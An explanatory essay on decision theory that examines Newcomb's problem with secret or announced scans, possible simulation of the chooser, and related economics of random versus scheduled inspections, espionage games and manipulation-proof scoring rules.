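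Weber presents this as a resolution of Newcomb's paradox, but it applies only if the subject doubts the standard puzzle's rule that the boxes are final. For someone who fully accepts that rule, p = 0 and Weber's analysis favours taking both boxes. The result may be more useful for explaining why people one-box in experiments. According to the instructions Neal quotes, Shafir and Tversky asked participants to tell the person in charge their choice before pressing a key, to make sure the program did not change its guess. The stakes were 20 sure points and a possible 250, so a participant who thought the chance of such cheating was above 8 percent had a causal reason to take only Box B. In Naito and Shirado's $3 game, the chance would have to be above one in three. Neither experiment measured this suspicion, so it is unknown how many one-boxers acted on it.

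Uncertainty that lasts until the choice can also make it easier to intend to take one box. A subject who expects p to be above 0.001 when she stands in front of the boxes expects to have a good reason to take only one, so she can sincerely intend to do so and does not face the difficulty Kavka described. A secret scan that must come before the choice does not help her in this way, because she knows it will be over by then.

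### Adding the metapredictor

Bostrom's full problem adds a Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the subject and the Predictor. It tells her that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will move after her, or she will take only the opaque box and the Predictor has already moved.

An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. If she takes both boxes, the Predictor will see her do so and leave the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. If she takes one, the Predictor has already forecast her choice, probably correctly, and she can expect RM. This is more than $1,000 even if the Predictor recognises only one in every hundred one-boxers.

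The causal decision theorist gets into a loop, which Bostrom thinks is endless because each preliminary decision undermines itself. If she expects to take both boxes, she concludes that the Predictor has not yet moved. Her choice will then determine what is in the opaque box, so she should take only that one. But if she expects to take only the opaque box, she concludes that the Predictor has already moved and that she should take both.

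The loop looks less hopeless if she can be partly sure of what she will do. Let c be the probability she assigns to taking one box. If she trusts the Metapredictor completely, the probability that the Predictor has not moved is 1 − c, and the causal gain from one-boxing is

(1 − c)M − k.

This is positive when c is below 0.999 and negative when it is above. A subject who adjusts her expectations as she deliberates can settle at 0.999, where the two choices seem equally good. She is then almost sure to take one box, though she has no reason to prefer it under causal decision theory.

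It is unclear what the subject should do once she has reached this point. Gallow discusses Joyce's treatment of a similar case, in which an evil genius predicts which of two vials the subject will drink from and poisons it. As soon as the subject leans towards one vial, the other looks safer. Joyce says she should deliberate until neither looks better and then pick one without reasoning further. Gallow is not satisfied, because such picks still lead to the poison 60 percent of the time, and Joyce agrees that one should pay a small sum to avoid leaving a pick like this to one's future self. The objection seems weaker in Bostrom's problem, because a subject whose picks match her expectations takes one box 999 times in 1,000 and usually finds the million.

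With the classic sums, the loop also requires a Metapredictor that is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose its statement is false one time in a hundred, whichever choice she makes. Even if she is certain that she will take one box, there is then a 1 percent chance that the Predictor has not moved, which gives one-boxing an expected gain of $9,000 over two-boxing. Causal decision theory therefore favours one box whatever she expects to do, so there is no loop. Bostrom says only that the Metapredictor's record is excellent, while Yudkowsky's retelling makes it perfect.

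### Scanners that look like ordinary objects

A subject may know that scanners are present without being able to recognise them. In *Newcomb University*, a philosophy paper written as a short play, Elga (2020) imagines a building where some electrical outlets contain brain scanners. If the scanner predicts that a passer-by will touch the outlet, touching it gives him a shock and leaving it alone gives him a slightly stronger one. If it predicts that he will leave the outlet alone, he gets no shock either way, and touching it plays a pleasant melody.

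Touching is better in both cases, so Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. People who walk past are never hurt. The scanning outlets look exactly like ordinary ones, and Causey has recently learned that all the outlets one floor up are ordinary, so he gained nothing from the shocks he got there.

Not knowing whether an outlet contains a scanner is different from not knowing when the scan happens, and it matters to a causal reasoner even at the moment of choice. Suppose a normal shock causes Causey 10 units of pain and the stronger one causes 12, and he is sure that any scanner has predicted his touch. Touching a scanner spares him 2 units, and touching an ordinary outlet causes him 10. He should touch an outlet only if he is more than 5/6 sure that it contains a scanner. Elga suggests that readers may find Causey foolish because they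 suspect, on behalf of Ms Neutra, the visitor he is showing around, that the outlets might be ordinary. If Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, he should leave the outlets alone according to causal decision theory too.

Causey meets the scanners repeatedly, so he could also benefit from changing his habits. One of the replies Elga lists as open to causal decision theorists is that everyone should agree that a person who expects to be near many such outlets would benefit from becoming someone who does not touch them. A lasting change of character would influence every later scan, even if he did not know when or where it took place.

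### A disposition formed in ignorance

None of this would have helped the subject in Gallow's story. The evil genius scanned her brain several years before she heard of the game, when she suspected nothing. If she had suspected the scheme then, she would have had a causal reason to bind herself to pay the £1,000, given the genius's 60 percent reliability, as long as she thought the chance that the scan was still to come was at least slightly above 1 in 200.

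In a similar case from Elga's play, a device that looks like a smoke detector scans Neutra a week before she learns about the scan. If it predicted that she would shock Professor Evidentia with a stun gun today, it left Evidentia alone, but if it predicted that she would not, it had Evidentia shocked twenty times last week. Neutra does not want to hurt anyone. An evidential decision theorist in her place would fire the stun gun, because doing so would be evidence that Evidentia was not shocked last week. A causal decision theorist would not fire, because it would only add one more shock.

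Neutra now knows about the prediction, so her choice today can be a response to it. Her disposition last week influenced the prediction but could not have been a response to it, because she had never heard of the detector. If she was unwilling to hurt people then, it was for other reasons.

A person can form a disposition about predictions in general without knowing that she is being predicted. Before Gallow's subject heard of the genius, she may already have been inclined to treat her own choices as evidence, perhaps because of a statistics course. Someone who knew this could forecast that she would pay if the situation arose. When she pays, she does so because of the prediction, but she didn't form the habit that led to the large cheque in response to it. Such a loose connection between habit and prediction would not make a Predictor nearly perfect, but it might be enough for 60 percent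 accuracy.

One might conclude that people should become disposed to take one box in any Newcomb problem, even if they have no reason to expect a Predictor, in case they are scanned without warning. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and reports that Spohn endorses it.

Schwarz objects with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon tries to detect what the subject would do in Newcomb's problem and then offers her two different boxes. The demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both of Newcomb's boxes, and nothing if she would take only one. Everybody should take both of the demon's boxes, but people disposed to one-box in the original problem will usually get only $1,000.

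If the predictor is 90% reliable (R = 0.9), a disposition to one-box is worth $799,000 to someone who later faces Newcomb's problem and costs $800,000 to someone who later faces the demon. Adopting the disposition in advance therefore pays only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the demon. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is, and a person who doesn't suspect a scan has no evidence either way.

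A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the two cases are not equally common. People often trust others or give them power because they judge them reliable, while demons who reward the opposite are rare. Someone known to keep her word will therefore do better over a lifetime, even if she never finds out who was assessing her. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, and doubted that everyday cases are Newcomb problems once these concerns are included. A person who values honesty for its own sake has a reason to keep her word whether or not anybody predicted it.

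## What if the subject may itself be the predictor's simulation?

Once the scan is over, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because her thinking comes too late to influence the prediction. But a Predictor might work by running a detailed copy of her mind and seeing which boxes the copy takes. The copy deliberates before the Predictor fills the opaque box. If the subject can't rule out that she is the copy, she can't be sure that her thinking comes too late.

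### Why a Predictor might need a copy

Neal expects that a Predictor who forecasts from groups of people could become more accurate by using narrower groups, but no group in the Predictor's data would match a person down to the strength of her synapses. Her choice might also depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts and of the room she is in. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues similarly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He calls the task "you-complete", meaning that a reliable Predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of the person.

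In Neal's version, the Predictor measures the subject's brain and body in the examination room, then runs a simulation of her faster than real time so that it finishes before she starts deliberating. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A good enough copy may be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulation could be a conscious being much like the subject, but that some people's simulations would quite often choose differently from them.

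Neal assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view the copy is conscious. It seems to remember the examination room and to see two boxes. The Predictor also has to hide from the copy that it is a copy. If the copy knew, it could take one box to get the million put in, and an original who knew she was real could take both. The prediction would then fail. So neither can tell whether she is the copy or the original.

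### The causal calculation

Suppose the subject wants the original to get as much money as possible, whether or not she is the original. Let s be her probability that she is the copy.

- If she is the copy, taking one box causes the Predictor to put in the million. The original gains M, whatever the original then takes.
- If she is the original, the contents are fixed, and taking one box loses her k.

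The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore sM − (1 − s)k, and one-boxing pays when

sM > (1 − s)k, or s > k/(M + k).

With the classic sums, one-boxing has the higher expected value if s, the subject's probability of being the simulation, exceeds 1/1001. In the game with $3 and a sure $1, s has to exceed 1/4. Neal sets s at 1/2 because there is one copy and one original, which makes one-boxing worth $499,500 more than two-boxing with the classic sums. Dominance no longer favours two-boxing, because two-boxing is better only if she is the original.

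Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box here. Neal calculates the advantage of doing so as $999,000 × R, about twice the causal figure when R is close to 1. Her taking one box is evidence that her counterpart does too, so the evidential figure includes the benefit of both choices, while the causal figure includes only the effect of her own.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal applied an early version of this argument to Nozick's friend behind the boxes. If the subject is a simulation, the friend may not be there. Neal thinks a friend who is there and understands the situation would advise taking only the opaque box, presumably because the friend can't be sure that he is real either.

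This uncertainty is different from not knowing when a secret scan takes place. With a secret scan, the subject knows who she is but not whether she can still influence the prediction by binding herself. Her chance of doing so depends on the probability q that the scan is still to come. A subject who may be a simulation does not know whether her present deliberation is part of the prediction, even if the Predictor has announced and finished the scan and she remembers all of it. Looking at a clock would not help, because the simulated copy would see a clock showing the same time.

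### How likely is it that she is the copy?

An s of 1/2 seems natural if the Predictor always runs exactly one copy. The right value is less clear if it runs a copy only some of the time. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a Predictor that is 75 percent accurate because it tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the subject and bases its prediction on what the copy does, and on heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random.

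This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about how probable she should think each result of the toss is when she wakes. There are two main rules:

- Halfing keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, because the subject would find herself in front of the boxes either way. She then splits the tails half equally between copy and original, so s is 1/4.
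- Thirding counts how many of her there are on average. Heads has one original and tails has an original and a copy, and each of the three gets the same probability, so s is 1/3.

Both figures are far above 1/1001, so the dispute makes no difference with the classic sums, but it can matter when the prize is small. Suppose the Predictor in the $3 game runs a copy 40 percent of the time and otherwise guesses at random, which makes it 70 percent accurate. A causal decision theorist who uses halfing gets an s of 0.2, below the threshold of 1/4, and takes both boxes, while one who uses thirding gets about 0.29 and takes one.

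Thirding agrees with the evidential recommendation in this example and for every Predictor of this type. With thirding, s/(1 − s) equals 2R − 1, so causal reasoning recommends one-boxing when (2R − 1)M > k, which is also the evidential condition. Cooper and colleagues trace this to a result by Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). If a prediction works entirely through exact copies, a causal reasoner who uses thirding can endorse, when choosing, the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

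A subject may only suspect that the Predictor uses simulation. With the classic sums, a causal decision theorist who uses halfing should take one box if she thinks the chance of this is more than about 1 in 500. If she uses thirding, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. Telling her how the Predictor works can therefore change what she should do, even after the scan is over.

### Several unreliable copies

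A Predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations, with some randomness in each, and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three, in which the subject and her copies may all choose at random. If each of them independently takes one box with probability p, the original's expected payoff is

M(3p² − 2p³) + k(1 − p).

The first term is $1,000,000 times the probability that at least two of the three copies take one box. With the classic sums, the payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. Always taking one box pays eight cents less. In the $3 game, the best p is about 0.94 and the payoff is about $3.03. That is only three cents more than always taking one box pays, but the gain is much larger in proportion to the prize.

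Randomising helps because a single copy that takes both boxes can't change the majority, while an original who takes both collects the extra k. The subject can work this out from the inside. She is a copy with probability 3/4, and her choice then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The causal gain from one-boxing is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p)M − (1/4)k,

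which is zero at the same p of 0.99983. If she expects everyone to take one box more often than that, she does better with two, and if she expects them to do it slightly less often, she does better with one. Neal takes this as evidence against treating the original and the simulations as a single person who must always make a single choice.

The formula also allows a much worse outcome. Suppose the subject is sure that all the others will take both boxes. The other two copies then never disagree, so her choice can't fill the box and she should take both as well. All four reason correctly by causal standards, and the original leaves with $1,000. This happens only if she assigns one-boxing a probability below about 1 in 6,000. That may be unlikely, but causal decision theory does not rule it out.

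### When both boxes are transparent

The possibility of simulation also complicates the usual advice to take both boxes when the subject can see the million, because a Predictor that simulates her has to show the copy something. It might show the copy a full box, and put a million in the real box only if the copy leaves the $1,000.

A subject who may be the predictor's simulation can't conclude that the million she sees exists. If she is someone who leaves the $1,000, both she and her copy see a full box, and she is the copy with probability 1/2. If she is someone who takes both, the real box is empty and only the copy sees a full one. In that case, seeing the million should convince her that she is the copy, and she should leave the $1,000 to get the real box filled. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking only one box even though the million is visible.

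The answer changes if the Predictor shows its copy an empty box instead. A subject who sees a million then knows that she is the original and can take both boxes. A subject who sees an empty box may be the copy, so she has a causal reason to leave the $1,000. Neal points out that if someone takes one box when she sees the million and both when she doesn't, either prediction about her would be correct. What the Predictor shows her copy then determines the prediction, so she gets the million if the copy sees a full box and $1,000 if it sees an empty one.

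### Does the copy have to be conscious, and does it have to care?

The argument assumes that accurate prediction requires simulation, which is plausible only when the accuracy is near perfect. A Predictor that is right 80 percent of the time may just have good records, and Neal still recommends taking both boxes in that case. He adds that the appeal of one-boxing against a nearly infallible Predictor does not favour evidential over causal decision theory, because one should take only one box under both theories if such accuracy requires simulation.

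Cooper and colleagues suggest that a subject might identify with the prediction even if it is not a simulation. If something is sure to match her choice, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself. This would extend the argument to many more Predictors, but it is harder to believe, because a conscious copy could be having the thoughts she is having now, while a forecast based on church membership lists involves no thoughts that could be hers.

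Someone who rejects functionalism may hold that a simulation has no experiences. The subject knows that she has experiences, so she can conclude that she is the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the simulation like any other statistical forecast and take both boxes. An accurate copy would reason the same way, "conclude" that it was conscious and take both boxes too, which would leave the real box empty. An evidential decision theorist would see this as a reason to take one box, but a causal decision theorist who is certain that she is the original would not.

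The copy must also care about the original's money. The Predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so a copy that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice. A subject who cares only about herself should therefore decide as if she were the original, and causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her future self either.

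This is a controversial view of personal identity, and decision theorists usually take people's preferences as given. But the copy needs to care only a little about the original for the argument to work. With the classic sums and an s of 1/2, the copy must value a dollar for the original slightly more than a thousandth as much as the original would.

### Can this rescue causal decision theory in general?

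Some critics of causal decision theory accept that a subject who cares about the original may have a causal reason to take one box, but deny that uncertainty about who one is can save the theory in general. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two perfect copies of a deterministic program. Each can either send the other a million dollars or keep $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They run the same code on the same inputs, so they always make the same choice and end up with either a million dollars each or $1,000 each. But whichever copy a program is, sending the million costs it $1,000 and benefits only the other copy. Causal decision theory therefore recommends keeping the $1,000, even if the program doesn't know which copy it is.

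The critics also describe copies that can tell themselves apart, for example because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one. The hats hardly affect how they reason, so their choices remain closely linked, but each knows which one it is. A Predictor that relies on genes doesn't need a copy. If one should cooperate or take one box in these cases, as the critics believe, the reason can't be that one might be somebody else.

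This is a strong objection to using simulation as a general defence of one-boxing, but Neal doesn't use simulation that way. He thinks two similar people in a Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, and a subject whose Predictor relies on statistics should take both boxes. His argument and the critics' therefore conflict only if one already thinks cooperation is rational in such cases.

Cooper and colleagues try to build the general defence that the critics think impossible. They let the subject assign some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on hers, even if its situation visibly differs from hers, as with a twin in different-coloured shoes. They show that if the dependence is smooth, meaning that a small change in her probability of taking one box changes the prediction only slightly, some assignment of these probabilities always makes the policy that is best to choose in advance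 acceptable to a causal reasoner. But other policies can be acceptable too, including the worst one in one of their examples.

The method can also fail when the dependence is not smooth. Nozick's original rules contain such a jump, because the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, however likely she is to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with a jump, the best advance policy is unacceptable under every rule that gives some probability to being an exact copy and none to being in a situation that never arises. Even where the method works, a woman who sees that her own shoes are blue may have to give some probability to being the twin in red ones. It is doubtful that this probability is still a belief about who she is, and it may just be a number chosen to make causal decision theory give the desired answer.

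## Does hiding a scan change behaviour more than announcing it?

A subject who can't tell when a scan will come has some reason to be ready for it every day. If she knows the date, she has a much stronger reason to be ready on that day and none on the others. Whether a hidden or an announced scan changes her behaviour more depends mainly on how burdensome it is for her to be ready.

### One scan in a hundred days

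Suppose a Predictor will scan two people, Ana and Beth, on one of the next 100 days, each equally likely. The scan is a state reading. The Predictor puts $1,000 in a person's opaque box if it finds that she intends, at that moment, to take only that box. Its readings are right nine times in ten. Keeping up the intention takes effort, which Ana would pay $5 a day to avoid and Beth $10. The example leaves aside Kavka's doubt about whether people can sincerely intend to do what they expect to have no reason to do.

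Being resolved on the day of the scan raises the chance of the prize from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth $800. If the women don't know the day and would not notice the scan, each day has a 1 in 100 chance of being the scan day, so a day's resolve is worth $8. Ana therefore stays resolved for all 100 days, while Beth is never resolved. If the Predictor announces the day, resolve on that day is worth the full $800, and both women are resolved only on that day.

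If they notice the scan when it happens, perhaps because they have to lie in a machine, the chance that it will come today grows with every day that passes without it, because fewer days are left. On day t the chance is 1/(101 − t), which makes that day's resolve worth $800/(101 − t). That value reaches $10, Beth's break-even point, on day 21. She starts on day 22, when it first exceeds $10, and stops once the scan has happened. If the scan happens in the first 21 days, she never starts.

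The Predictor could also announce a period instead of a day. If it announces a 79-day period, resolve is worth about $10.13 each day, which is enough to keep even Beth resolved throughout.

| What they know about the scan | Ana's days of resolve | Beth's days of resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It falls on one of 100 days, and they would not notice it | 100 | 0 |
| It falls on one of 100 days, and they would notice it | 50.5 on average | 31.6 on average |
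| It falls on one of 79 named days, and they would not notice it | 79 | 79 |
| The exact day | 1 | 1 |

A secret scan changes Ana's behaviour far more than an announced one, while the reverse is true for Beth. In a larger population, a secret and unnoticeable scan produces more days of resolve than an announced one as long as more than 1% of people can keep up their resolve for less than $8 a day.

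If the scan is announced, more people are resolved when it comes. Announcing it is also better for the subjects. Ana's expected prize, minus her effort, is $895 if she knows the day and $400 if she doesn't. But a Predictor that wants to know what people are like on ordinary days learns little from an announced scan, because Ana and Beth look the same on the day of the scan. A secret scan would tell them apart nine times in ten.

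All this applies only to a state reading, since resolve that lapses before the choice earns nothing against an act forecast.

### Hidden and announced tests

Economists have studied the same trade-off in policing and education. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the deterrence of speeding to analyse high-stakes school tests. Such tests may lead teachers and pupils to ignore everything that isn't tested. A speed trap resembles a state reading because it catches only people who are speeding as they pass it.

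In an invented example, a teacher wants pupils to learn 100 facts but has time to ask about only ten. A right answer is worth as much to a pupil as an hour of free time. If the teacher keeps the questions secret, each fact has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up, so learning it is worth six minutes. A quick pupil who needs four minutes per fact learns all 100, and a slow one who needs 15 minutes learns none. If the teacher announces the ten questions, both pupils learn only those ten. The class as a whole learns more with the announcement only if more than nine pupils in ten are slow.

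Lazear concludes that incentives have to be concentrated for people who find the required behaviour difficult, which for slow learners means announcing exactly what the test requires. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) reports that Lazear favours predictable monitoring when monitoring is very expensive and random monitoring otherwise. If the teacher in the example can ask only five questions, a secret test makes each fact worth three minutes, so even the quick pupil gives up. An announced test still gets everyone to learn five facts.

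This may be why police sometimes announce crackdowns on speeding or drink-driving. When there are too few patrols to worry anyone, a publicised crackdown still changes what people do in that area that evening.

### When effort has lasting effects

Ana can drop her resolve overnight, but the state of a restaurant's kitchen or a pupil's grasp of algebra changes more slowly. Preparing the day before an announced inspection or test therefore achieves less, and neglect in the preceding weeks may still show.

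Varas and colleagues model a firm whose product is either high or low quality. Effort makes high quality more likely, and quality tends to persist. A regulator can pay to inspect the firm and publishes what it finds, and the firm earns more when its customers think well of it. If inspections come on fixed dates, the firm may work hard shortly before each one and slacken straight afterwards, which is known as "window dressing".

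The advantage of random dates can be calculated from their assumptions. Let λ be the rate at which the effect of past effort wears off, r the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and k the cost of effort, where a perfect reputation earns the firm 1 a year. If τ is the time until the next inspection, effort pays at a given moment when

λ/(r + λ) × E[e^(−(r + λ)τ)] ≥ k,

where E stands for the average over the possible dates. The sooner the next inspection is likely to come, the larger the left side.

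If λ is 0.9 a year, r is 0.1 and k is 0.45, the average of e^(−τ) has to be at least one half. With fixed dates, the firm's motivation is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep the firm working even then, the regulator has to inspect every 8.3 months, or 1.44 times a year. If inspections instead arrive at random at a constant rate, the firm always expects the same wait, and an average of one a year is enough. Random timing needs about 30 percent fewer inspections because fixed dates that make the threat strong enough at the start of each interval make it stronger than necessary later on.

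Random inspections are less useful for gathering information, since an inspection a week after the last one will probably reveal nothing new. Varas and colleagues show that a regulator that mainly wants information should therefore inspect at regular intervals. If it also wants to influence firms' behaviour, it should leave each firm alone for a fixed time after an inspection, then inspect a certain fraction of firms, and inspect the rest at random after that. They note that restaurant hygiene programmes typically use random inspections, while the US Federal Aviation Administration requires some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

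Secrecy can lose its advantage if the scan reveals what someone did earlier. Suppose Ana and Beth's Predictor announces that it will examine them on day 100, and it can tell from records whether they have been resolved every day until then. Staying resolved for all 100 days earns $800, or $8 a day, so Ana does it and Beth doesn't, exactly as when the date was secret. An early date wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody has any reason to stay resolved after an announced scan on day 12.

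When any lapse leaves a permanent trace, the best timing for inspections depends on how lapses affect how long the arrangement lasts. A researcher who idles delays the discovery that would end her project, so she will probably still be there when a distant inspection comes. Inspecting at fixed intervals is therefore the cheapest way to keep her working. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection, so the threat of one does little to deter neglect unless the inspector might come soon. For the bank, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest, provided that each one reliably detects past neglect.

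### Plans that may leak

The people in these models respond to the chance that someone will inspect their state or their work. In other models, one player may discover another's plan before acting and respond to it, which is closer to what Newcomb's Predictor does.

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a large sum p. If neither firm could learn the other's plans, this would be a Prisoner's Dilemma and both would sue. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the discussion leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If each firm believes that the other will sue only if it learns of a plan to sue, the expected gain from suing is r − εp, so neither firm sues if εp is greater than r.

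Suppose that a firm gains $20,000 by suing and that being sued costs it $1,000,000. Planning to sue then breaks even if 2 percent of board meetings leak. If 3 percent leak and nobody knows which, planning to sue loses $10,000 on average, so the firms never do it. If each firm knew in advance whether its own meeting would leak, it would hold back in those 3 percent of cases and sue in the other 97 percent. If only 1 percent leaked, the hidden risk would change nothing, while advance notice would still prevent a few lawsuits. The firms are like Ana when 3 percent of meetings leak and like Beth when 1 percent do.

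In ordinary game theory, a player chooses the best response to what she believes the others are doing, and assumes that their actions would stay the same if she changed her mind. Halpern and Pass let her believe that changing her plans would change what the others do. They define her as rational if no other strategy would give her a higher payoff, given the reactions she expects. A causal decision theorist can accept this when her plan leaks before the other player acts, because the plan then affects what the other player does.

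The possibility of a leak makes cooperation reasonable but not compulsory. Halpern and Pass ask which strategies are compatible with everyone being rational and believing that the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies. They find that this excludes a strategy only if its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. They then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. In the lawsuit game, the worst result of suing is r − p and the best result of not suing is 0. Since p is greater than r, the test excludes neither. Two firms can still rationally sue each other if they expect leaks to provoke no reaction.

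*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the same idea to social dilemmas, where cooperating is costly but benefits others. Each player believes that if she switches strategy, the other will detect it with probability α and switch in response. Suppose cooperating costs her c and gives the other player b. She thinks he will cooperate with probability β, but will defect if he detects that she means to. Cooperating is then worth βb − c to her and defecting is worth β(1 − α)b, so she should cooperate if αβb > c. If the benefit is $10, the cost is $2 and she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is willing to cooperate, she should cooperate if the chance of detection is above one in three. If she thinks that he is only 20 percent likely to be willing, even certain detection would leave her indifferent, because the $2 she would expect to lose by defecting equals the cost of cooperating.

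Matsui (1989) reached the stronger conclusion indicated by his title, *Information leakage forces cooperation*, for repeated two-player games with some probability of espionage. A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for responding to whatever the other player does, so a player who obtains the opponent's strategy by spying learns how the opponent will respond to every future move.

A leak also raises a question about what counts as a plan. Halpern and Pass considered representing each leak as a separate step, after which players could revise their plans and the new plans might leak too. They decided against it partly because it is unclear what "intending" an act would mean for someone who may revise her plan when she receives leaked information. For example, she may plan to do it only if nothing leaks. A Predictor reading her mind would also have to decide whether that counts as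 intending it, and the answer might affect whether its reading was correct.

### When looking has a price

Unlike an accidental leak, spying is a choice. Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, study games in which one player can buy information, possibly wrong, about how the other has decided to respond. Their examples include the chain-store game, in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and an established store decides whether to fight with ruinously low prices or share the market. Fighting hurts both of them, but if the store could convince newcomers that it would fight, they would stay out and it would not have to.

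A simplified version shows what difference secrecy makes. The payoffs are:

| | Newcomer gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, store shares | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomer enters, store fights | −1 | 0 |

The store fixes its plan in advance. The newcomer can either enter without looking or pay 0.1 to spy, which reveals the plan for certain. A newcomer that spies enters only if the store plans to share. If newcomers never spy, every store should plan to share, since a plan to fight deters nobody. If the store knows the newcomer will spy, it should plan to fight, because the newcomer will see this and stay out.

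When the store can't tell whether the newcomer is spying, both sides have to randomize. Planning to fight earns the store 2 if the newcomer spies and 0 if it doesn't, while planning to share always earns 1, so the two plans are equally good if half of all newcomers spy. Spying saves a newcomer from losing 1 whenever the store plans to fight, so it is worth exactly its price of 0.1 if 10 percent of stores plan to fight. If the price doubled to 0.2, half of the newcomers would still spy, but 20 percent of stores would plan to fight.

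Solan and Yariv find something similar in a wide class of games where each player has two choices. The price determines whether the spy buys information, but not how much. In an earlier working paper, *Games with Espionage* (1998), they also find that stores split when espionage is cheap enough, with some fighting and others sharing.

In this example, announcing the scan changes plans much more than hiding it does. All stores plan to fight when they know a newcomer will look, but only one in ten does when looking is secret. Lazear's police have a fixed number of patrols to place, but the newcomer bases how often it looks on what the stores are doing, and it has no reason to look if nearly all of them share.

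The newcomer would also never choose to spy openly, because it would pay 0.1 to learn that it should stay out. Spying in secret earns it 0.8 on average, but it would earn 1 if everyone knew that spying was impossible, because all stores would then share the market. The newcomer would therefore benefit from being able to prove that it isn't spying.

### Suspicion that fades

Beth became more careful as days passed without a scan because she was sure that it would come by day 100. Someone who only suspects that a Predictor exists may become less careful. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that somebody means to scan her. If somebody does, she expects a 2 percent chance of a scan each day until it happens, and she would notice it. On the first day her resolve is worth $8, as before. But each day without a scan is evidence that nobody means to scan her. After 40 such days her resolve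 is worth less than the $5 it costs her, so she gives it up on day 41.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may or may not be listening to a target. The target decides how honestly to communicate, and may hide her plans or mislead if she suspects a listener. In each period, the spy can act boldly on what the target has said, which reveals that someone is listening, or hold back, which makes her less suspicious. As her suspicion falls, her messages become more truthful, and acting on them becomes more tempting.

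People often fail to show that patience. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, ran a two-stage laboratory game of hide-and-seek. The seeker gains and the hider loses whenever their choices match. After the first stage, the hider sees what the seeker chose and decides whether to continue. A seeker who has secretly seen the hider's choice can match it at once or feign ignorance and wait for the second stage. Waiting is better when the first stage is worth little.

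A substantial share of the spying players failed to feign ignorance, even though this cost them money. They mostly predicted correctly how suspicious their opponents would be, so misjudgment of the opponent doesn't seem to explain the failure. They learned only moderately from experience. Lee's result concerns the person who spies more than the person who suspects being spied on, but it suggests that a Predictor run by people may have trouble keeping its scans secret if the subject can see it act on what it learns.

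### Experiments with brain signals and scoring rules

The models give clear predictions about secret and announced scans, but the evidence on real people is indirect. One relevant experiment, by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, used a real predictor that worked from brain signals. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they wanted. They earned points if they pressed before a red light signalled them to stop.

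In the first phase the red light came on at random. The experimenters used recordings of brain activity from this phase to train a computer to recognise the readiness potential, a signal that builds up before people move of their own accord. In the second phase the computer monitored brain activity for this signal and was meant to turn on the red light before the participant pressed.

Participants could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which includes the research group's own account, adds that this point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next. The computer was thus making a state reading that people could falsify until that point.

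This finding is about people who have just seen a stop signal, so it doesn't show whether knowing about the predictor changes when they choose to move. Experimenters could help answer that with the same equipment by comparing how people time their presses when they think the red light is random and when they know that a computer is reading their brain activity. Telling the informed group to beat the computer would make the results harder to interpret, because any difference in timing could come from the new goal rather than the knowledge.

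Other research concerns how a prediction works rather than when it happens. Lenders and courts increasingly use algorithms that score people on their observed behaviour, and people who know the scoring rule can change their behaviour to get a better score. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed a way to build rules that stay accurate even if everyone knows them, by accounting for how hard each kind of behaviour is to change.

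When people know how they are scored, equally reliable people can get different scores because some find it easier to adapt. Suppose a lender gives six points for each unit of some behaviour, and each point is worth a dollar to the applicant. If changing the behaviour by d units costs her (c/2)d² dollars, she changes it by 6/c units. An applicant with c = 2 changes it by three units and gains 18 points, while an equally reliable one with c = 6 changes it by one unit and gains six, a gap of 12 points. If the lender gives only three points per unit, they change it by one and a half units and half a unit, and the gap falls to three points. Halving the weight cuts the distortion to a quarter, so the lender may do better with a lower weight, even one that would have predicted slightly less well before anyone knew about the rule.

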